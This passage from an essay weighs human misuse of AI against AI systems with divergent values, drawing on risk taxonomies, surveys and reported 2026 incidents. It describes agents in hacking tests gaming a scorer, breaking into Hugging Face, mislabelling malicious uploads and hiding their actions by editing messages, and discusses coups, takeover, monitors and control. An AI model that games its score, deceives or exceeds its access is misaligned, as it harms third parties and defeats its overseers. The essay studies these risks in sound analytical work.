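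The searches found very little reasoning about how to deceive humans, as opposed to automated checks. The agents may have seldom thought about people, or the searches may have missed it when they did. Finding no statement of intent is also weaker evidence than finding one, because an agent can deceive someone without writing down that it means to. Some of the agents gave bland and false descriptions to the malicious material they left on Hugging Face.

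The agents' actions are therefore a useful check on what they wrote. They had the correct flags for days but kept working on the scorer, which is hard to explain unless they were pursuing the score. They also took risks for one another that an agent seeking only its own score would have refused. Although they gained extensive access to another company's systems, neither they nor the models in the other incidents are known to have destroyed anything merely to cause damage. Pursuit of the score seems to explain most of the attack on Hugging Face, while the incidents at Anthropic and AISI better fit models pursuing a task past its limits. The evidence for hostility is weak in all three incidents.

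All three sets of incidents occurred in hacking tests, where the agents were assigned to break into computers and the developers had switched off many of the usual safeguards. An agent that handles invoices has less reason to attack anyone, so these incidents can't be used to estimate how often ordinary agents would behave this way. But the objection to the blackmail experiment does not fully apply here, because these agents acted against real people and companies, and nobody had written a plot for them.

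Researchers could learn more from experiments than from transcripts. They could repeat the July test and tell some agents truthfully that the scorer checks only the flag. Agents that wanted a good score should submit the flag and stop, agents devoted to the group might stay to help the others, and hostile agents would have no reason to leave Hugging Face alone. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigations of such incidents to establish whether an agent would have done worse in other circumstances and whether particular training runs had reinforced its behaviour. Both questions were outside the scope of the August investigation, and the investigators had no access to the model that had led the attack.

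## How human malice and value divergence compare as dangers

The agents that broke into Hugging Face don't seem to have wished the company harm, but most people who break into companies don't wish them harm either. A ransomware gang that locks a hospital's records wants the ransom, and would take it from a bank just as readily. Comparing human malice with AI indifference therefore leaves out most of the harm that people do. It is more useful to compare misuse, in which a person uses AI to cause harm intentionally, with harm that an AI system causes without being asked to. Researchers have sorted AI risks roughly this way for a decade, but they disagree about whose intentions matter.

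### One agent in five classifications

Suppose an agent, without being told to, breaks into a stranger's server because a file there would help it finish its job. It knows that the server is real, that its instructions don't allow the break-in, and that the owner will lose money.

In *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI*, Yampolskiy (2015) sorts dangerous systems by whether they became dangerous through someone's deliberate act, a mistake, their environment, or their own changes to themselves. Systems that behave identically can therefore fall into different categories. If a hacker reverses the sign of a system's objective, so that it maximizes cancer cases instead of curing cancer, that is a deliberate act. If a programmer reverses the sign by accident, as happened with GPT-2, it is a mistake. If a cosmic ray flipped the bit that stores the sign in the computer's memory, the cause would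 be the environment.

In 2019, most discussions of AI risk recognized only misuse and accidents. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) added *structural* risk, in which a technology changes circumstances so that even careful and well-meaning people make dangerous choices. They give the example of the railways of 1914. Some historians think interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilize all at once or not at all, which helped to start the First World War even though the trains ran as intended.

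*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's version, which groups risks by the safeguards they call for. In misuse the adversary is the user, while in misalignment it is the AI system, because the system knowingly causes harm that its developer didn't intend. In a mistake the system causes harm without knowing it, and in a structural risk no single person or system is at fault.

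The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts wrote for policymakers, divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. It lists loss of control over AI as a malfunction, alongside invented facts and faulty code. In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) classify each risk by who causes it, whether the harm is intentional, and whether it happens before or after deployment. They call a harm intentional if it is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, so the indifferent manager's poisoning of the river would count as intentional.

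| Classification | Where the agent belongs | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Yampolskiy | Mistake | Its developers didn't mean to build a burglar |
| Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Accident | It behaved in a way nobody intended |
| Shah and colleagues | Misalignment | It knew about the harm, and its developer didn't want it |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Malfunction | No malicious user was involved |
| Slattery and colleagues | Intentional harm by an AI system | It expected the harm |

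"Mistake", "accident" and "malfunction" describe what people intended, while the other two labels take account of what the agent knew. This difference affects the remedy. Engineers prevent accidents by testing, which exposes a faulty brake because the brake works the same way whether or not it is being tested. An agent that edits its old messages to hide what it did, as one did in the UK government's tests, needs precautions closer to those used against a dishonest employee.

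The developer can still be blamed for the break-in even if we call it an accident. The online essay *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* prompted a discussion of negligence, which falls somewhere between accident and misuse. In that discussion, Rohin Shah, the lead author of DeepMind's paper, pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. He thought the term "structural" was more likely to suggest that nobody in particular had done wrong.

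DeepMind's scheme defines both misuse and misalignment as harm that the developer doesn't want, so neither term would apply if a company built an AI system to help its chief executive seize power and the system did what the company intended. Shah and colleagues say that their four areas aren't exhaustive, but this is one of the worst cases to leave out.

### Why counting risks doesn't measure danger

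The repository's March 2026 version contains 1,725 risks from 74 earlier lists. Of the risks its researchers could code, they attributed 42% to AI systems and 38% to people. They classified 35% as intentional, 35% as unintentional, and the rest as unclear.

The largest group, 18%, is harm that people cause intentionally after a system has been deployed. Harm that AI systems cause unintentionally after deployment makes up 14%, and harm they cause intentionally after deployment makes up 5%. These percentages measure how often each kind of harm appears on lists of risks, so they don't show that malicious users are more than three times as dangerous as AI systems that knowingly do harm. Each entry has the same weight, whether it describes a plagiarized essay or a pandemic, and a risk that appears on ten lists can count ten times. Slattery and colleagues say they couldn't capture how likely or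 severe each risk is.

The shares also change as the researchers add lists, so a drop in the AI share doesn't mean AI has become safer. According to MIT Sloan, an earlier version attributed 51% of risks to AI systems and 34% to people.

The 2026 incidents show that the counts are a poor guide to which harms will occur. Slattery and colleagues treat a system as deployed once end users, not just its developers, are using it. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running an unreleased model in a developer's test, so the attack would count as intentional harm by AI before deployment. Less than 2% of the listed risks fall into that group. Hundreds of agents worked together in the attack, but only 7% of the lists mention dangers from AI systems interacting with one another.

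Records of real incidents are better evidence of what is already happening. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a project that uses language models to sort reported incidents into the repository's categories. But a catastrophe that has never happened can't appear in such records, however likely it is. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which draws on incident records collected by the OECD, accordingly notes that the main risks from advanced AI differ in both their severity and the evidence for them.

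### The case that people are the greater threat

Misuse is already common. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that criminals and government-linked attackers are using general-purpose AI in their operations. In one competition, an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, and attackers can use such findings as easily as defenders can.

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese government had used Claude to attack about thirty organizations and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80% to 90% of the work. The attackers had told Claude it was helping a security firm test its clients' defences. Better values might not have stopped the model, since a helpful person who believed the same story might have done the same.

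The evidence on biological weapons is less clear. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) cites two early studies in which people planned a biological attack using the internet, either with or without a language model. The two groups' plans were about equally viable. Models have improved a lot since then, and in 2025 several developers added safeguards because they couldn't rule out that new models would help novices make biological weapons. In April 2026 a group of scientists meeting in London warned that AI was reducing the expertise needed. It is still hard to tell how much the need for laboratory skill and equipment will hold people back.

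Preventing misuse is difficult partly because so many people have access. Almost a billion people use general-purpose AI in their daily lives. Suppose one in ten million of them, or about a hundred people, would use it to build a terrible weapon if they could. If safeguards have a 99% chance of stopping each one, the chance that at least one succeeds is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%.

#### Seizing power with obedient machines

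The most dangerous misuse may come from people who already have power. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI systems could replace the people who might refuse to help overthrow a government. They describe three ways this could happen. The head of a state or company could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that obey only him. Someone could secretly build loyalty to himself into systems that an army later adopts. Or a few people could keep the most capable models to themselves and use them to plan, hack and design weapons better than anyone else.

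All three routes require AI systems that reliably do what somebody wants, so solving the technical problem of misalignment would not block them and could make them easier. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung add that anyone who thinks a misaligned system could overpower humanity should think the same of whoever controlled an equally capable, obedient system. This seems right, since both dangers depend on the same premise about AI's power. A sceptic can't use doubts about that premise to dismiss only one of them.

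Yampolskiy claims that AI made malevolent on purpose is the most dangerous kind, because a malicious designer can deliberately include every defect that others would include by accident. This shows that the worst deliberate design is at least as bad as the worst accidental one, but not that anyone able to build such a system would want to. The organizations that can afford to train the most capable models mostly want profit or power, and they would lose both if everyone died.

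#### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a different reason to worry less about divergence. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, with people remaining in control. A business would try a system on minor jobs before trusting it with important ones. If the system pursued its goals recklessly, the business would find out early and stop using it. They consider catastrophic misalignment much more speculative than misuse.

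The 2026 incidents are mixed evidence for this view. As Narayanan and Kapoor would predict, agents behaved recklessly during testing, and developers discovered the problem before it caused a disaster. But some of those agents could reach real companies only because their developers had set up the tests badly, giving them access that nobody had decided to trust them with. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also found that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use. If a system can tell which jobs are minor, a good record on them is weaker evidence that it can be trusted with important ones.

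### The case that divergence is the greater threat

Misuse requires somebody who wants to do harm. A catastrophe from divergence requires only that well-meaning people fail. Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, show this with a fault tree, a diagram that engineers use to trace how separate failures combine into a disaster. In their model, superintelligent AI causes a global catastrophe only if six things are all true:

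1. An AI system can become superintelligent by repeatedly improving itself.
2. People build a system that can begin this process.
3. Attempts to contain it fail.
4. Attempts to give it safe goals fail.
5. It doesn't adopt safe goals by itself.
6. Nothing deters it from acting on its unsafe goals.

None of these six conditions requires anyone to mean harm. The catastrophe needs all six, so preventing any one of them is enough. That is less protection than it seems, because several of the conditions could have a common cause. For example, a developer rushing to beat a rival is likely to skimp on both safe goals and containment.

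Barrett and Baum consider only catastrophes caused by self-improving AI, but a system that never improved itself could also do great harm. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung give a simpler reason for concern. If people learned that superintelligent aliens were on their way to Earth and could choose to enslave or destroy humanity, they would not feel safe just because every argument about what the aliens wanted was flawed. The comparison makes it reasonable to worry about AI systems without proof that they will seek power. The comparison is weaker for systems that learn from human text, since people would know more about what those systems want than about what aliens want.

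Divergence could also affect many systems at once. The hundred would-be weapon makers in the earlier example are different people who mostly don't know one another, so the police don't have to catch them all at once. Copies of one AI model, however, have the same faults. If there is a 1% chance that a widely used model has a dangerous hidden goal, there is a 99% chance that none of its copies has it and a 1% chance that millions do. Society has much more practice dealing with a steady, low level of crime than with a danger that probably doesn't exist but would appear everywhere at the same time if it did.

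Finally, people may not be able to correct a misaligned system once it is powerful. Human tyrants grow old and die, and their successors sometimes reverse what they did. An AI system doesn't age, and most goals would give it a reason to stop anyone from changing those goals. The difference would be smaller for a dictator with AI, who could have a police force that never deserts him and could instruct it to keep enforcing his wishes after his death.

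A seizure of power by people is probably less likely to end in human extinction than one by an AI system. Nearly every human ruler has wanted some people around, such as family, admirers or at least subjects, while an AI system might not want anybody. Human rulers could still leave nearly everyone in misery.

Misuse is probably the greater danger at present, because it needs only existing models and people who already want to abuse them. Value divergence becomes more dangerous as AI systems gain the ability to act without human cooperation. How soon it becomes as dangerous as misuse depends mostly on whether training gives those systems the goals their developers intend, which nobody yet knows.

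### Harm without a villain or a misaligned system

Some harm comes from neither bad people nor AI systems with the wrong goals. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian, and investigators found that the car had detected her early enough to brake. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, engineers had turned off the emergency brake because they feared that frequent stops would make the car look worse than competitors' cars. They wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing their division. Replacing one engineer might have changed little, since the next would have been under the same pressure.

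*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) extends this reasoning to the whole of society. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because they need people to work, pay taxes, fight and take part. AI could gradually remove that need.

1. Businesses replace workers with AI systems because the systems are cheaper, and any business that refuses loses customers.
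2. Workers lose income, so businesses have less reason to make what ordinary people want.
3. Governments collect most of their revenue from automated businesses. Like states that live on oil, they depend less on their citizens' consent.
4. AI systems produce much of the culture and political argument that people use to decide what they want.
5. People may still be able to vote and protest, but they have less and less power to make anyone respond.

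Every AI system in this story could do exactly what its owner asks. Values diverge only when measured against the interests of everyone affected, the broadest of the usual baselines. On this argument, the comparison between AI systems and corporations could also stop being reassuring, because corporations would no longer need human staff.

Owners and voters would have years to notice the danger and react, and they could ask their AI advisers for a warning and a plan. Awareness alone may not prevent harm, since the engineers at Uber knew that they had turned off the brake. If anyone who acts alone falls behind, the outcome would depend on whether companies and governments could agree to act together. The process has hardly begun. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no effect on overall employment in the early evidence, though there were signs of weaker demand for young workers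 in some occupations, such as writing.

### Surveys that ask about both dangers

Expert surveys don't show that either danger is clearly more likely. In 2020 Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett sent a survey to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. The survey asked them to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and to estimate how likely each of several scenarios was to be the cause. Some scenarios involved AI systems with the wrong goals, and others involved war or deliberate misuse. Respondents spread their probabilities fairly evenly among the scenarios.

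In a much larger 2023 survey, Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers how much concern various scenarios deserved. False information, such as deepfakes, ranked first, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. The figure was 73% both for dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses, and for authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations. A powerful AI system causing a catastrophe because its goals were set wrongly was also an option but did not rank in the top five. The researchers did not necessarily think misuse would do more damage, since deepfakes already exist and someone can be more concerned about a likely harm than about a worse but less likely one.

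A more recent survey asked experts about probabilities instead of concern. PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030* reports that experts gave 18 of 24 categories of AI risk at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by late 2030, if people carry on as usual. The threshold for a catastrophe was fairly low, because anything over $100 billion in damage counted, and Hurricane Katrina cost more than that. The result suggests that experts see serious danger in many categories, but a category could meet this threshold without any risk of human extinction.

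Researchers who study AI safety often chose the field because they already thought the danger was great, and AI researchers in general may never have examined the arguments. The surveys are therefore better evidence that informed people disagree than that any particular ranking is right.

### Whether a malicious AI would be worse than an indifferent one

An indifferent system hurts people only when doing so is useful to it or when they are in the way. If it had taken control and no longer needed anything from the survivors, it would have no reason to go on hurting them. A malicious system would still have a reason, and it might keep people alive to make them suffer, which could be much worse than extinction.

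The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that tries to prevent suffering on a very large scale, has studied how this could come about. Its *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (2023) defines spite as a desire to frustrate what others want, for its own sake. One worry is that training could produce spite by rewarding a system for doing better than others. Suppose two agents play a game and each is rewarded only for its margin of victory. Each agent's reward is then its own score minus its opponent's, which gives the opponent a weight of −1 in Levine's formula. An agent trained this way should be willing to give up 2 points to make its opponent lose 3. It is unknown whether the agent would carry this attitude over from games to people, but developers could easily avoid the risk by rewarding agents for their own scores.

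Malice is also less likely than indifference, because it requires something in training to make people's suffering rewarding. The hostile characters that language models learn from human text show that this is possible, although so far they look more like performances than lasting aims. A small probability can still matter if the outcome is bad enough. If a malicious takeover were fifty times as bad as an indifferent one and a hundredth as likely, it would account for a third of their combined expected harm.

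In *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (2020), David Althaus and Tobias Baumann point to Hitler, Stalin and Mao as rulers who appear to have had strong psychopathic, narcissistic, manipulative or sadistic traits. They argue that people with such traits are often good at gaining power, and that advanced technology could let one of them do more lasting damage than any past dictator. They recommend research on tests of malevolence that people couldn't cheat, which might help keep those with such traits out of powerful positions.

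Diagnosing dead dictators from a distance is unreliable, and a government could easily abuse an official test of character to exclude its opponents. But Althaus and Baumann identify what may be the most likely source of a malicious AI, which is a malicious person. A system that faithfully pursued a sadist's goals would behave like a sadist even if nothing went wrong in training. An uploaded sadist would already have those goals. In these cases human malice and AI malice are the same danger, and better methods of making AI systems obedient would increase it.

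### Safeguards against both dangers

Some safeguards work whoever is behind an attack. When a volunteer refused to approve an AI agent's malicious code, his refusal would have protected the project just as well if a person had submitted it. Others depend on the motive. Checking customers' identities may stop a terrorist, but it won't stop an agent that misbehaves while working for an honest customer.

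| Safeguard | Against people who misuse AI | Against AI systems with divergent values |
|---|---|---|
| Checking who may use a model | Helps | Hardly helps, because honest users can be working with a misaligned system |
| Training a model to refuse harmful requests | Helps until someone finds a way round it | Helps little, because the harm needs no request |
| Giving better feedback in training, with AI systems helping people to judge difficult work | Helps little, and may help a malicious owner | Helps |
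| Removing dangerous knowledge from a model | Helps, if developers can do it | Helps for the same reason |
| Protecting a model's files from theft | Helps | Helps if it also prevents the model from copying itself elsewhere |
| Monitoring and limiting what an agent can do | Helps if the operator is honest | Helps if the system can't evade it |
| Testing for hidden loyalties or goals | Helps against a secretly planted loyalty | Helps against goals that arose in training |
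| Repairing weak software and preparing for emergencies | Helps | Helps |

In their plans for DeepMind, Shah and colleagues treat a possibly misaligned system as an *untrusted insider*, like an employee who might be a spy, and borrow many of their methods from computer security. A company that limits what its agents can reach therefore also limits the damage from a customer who turns them against others. These plans work less well against the company's own leaders, who can switch off the monitoring. Davidson and his co-authors recommend that several institutions share access to the most capable systems, so that no leader can use them alone.

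Narayanan and Kapoor would put most defences against misuse outside the model. A request for a persuasive e-mail often doesn't show whether the e-mail is for an advertisement or a fraud, but an e-mail provider can see that the same message has gone to a million strangers. Outside defences also keep working after a developer publishes a model's files, when nobody can recall the model and users can train away its refusals for little money.

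Refusal training is also weak because people can trick models into helping with harmful tasks, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note that no developer has managed to stop this. They also argue that many methods of aligning AI make misuse more dangerous. Training a model to be helpful and honest makes it more useful to murderers as well as doctors, unless its training against harmful requests holds. Someone with full access to a model can also use the methods that made it kind to make it cruel, as Anthropic's researchers acknowledged about one of their own techniques.

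A calculation shows when this trade-off matters. Suppose a misaligned system has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a system that does what its owners want has a 10% chance of causing one through misuse.

| Chance that developers align the system | Catastrophe from misalignment | Catastrophe from misuse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 5% | 30% |
| 90% | 5% | 9% | 14% |
| 100% | 0% | 10% | 10% |

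In this example, better alignment makes misuse more likely but reduces the total risk. If the owners were more dangerous than a misaligned system, the total risk would rise. Which danger is greater therefore determines whether making AI systems obey their owners is good for everyone else.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung suggest escaping the trade-off by aligning AI systems with the interests of everyone they affect instead of only their owners. Such a system would refuse to help with a coup. But it could also wrongly judge its owners' orders harmful and refuse them, and it would then have trouble telling attempts to correct it from attempts to misuse it.
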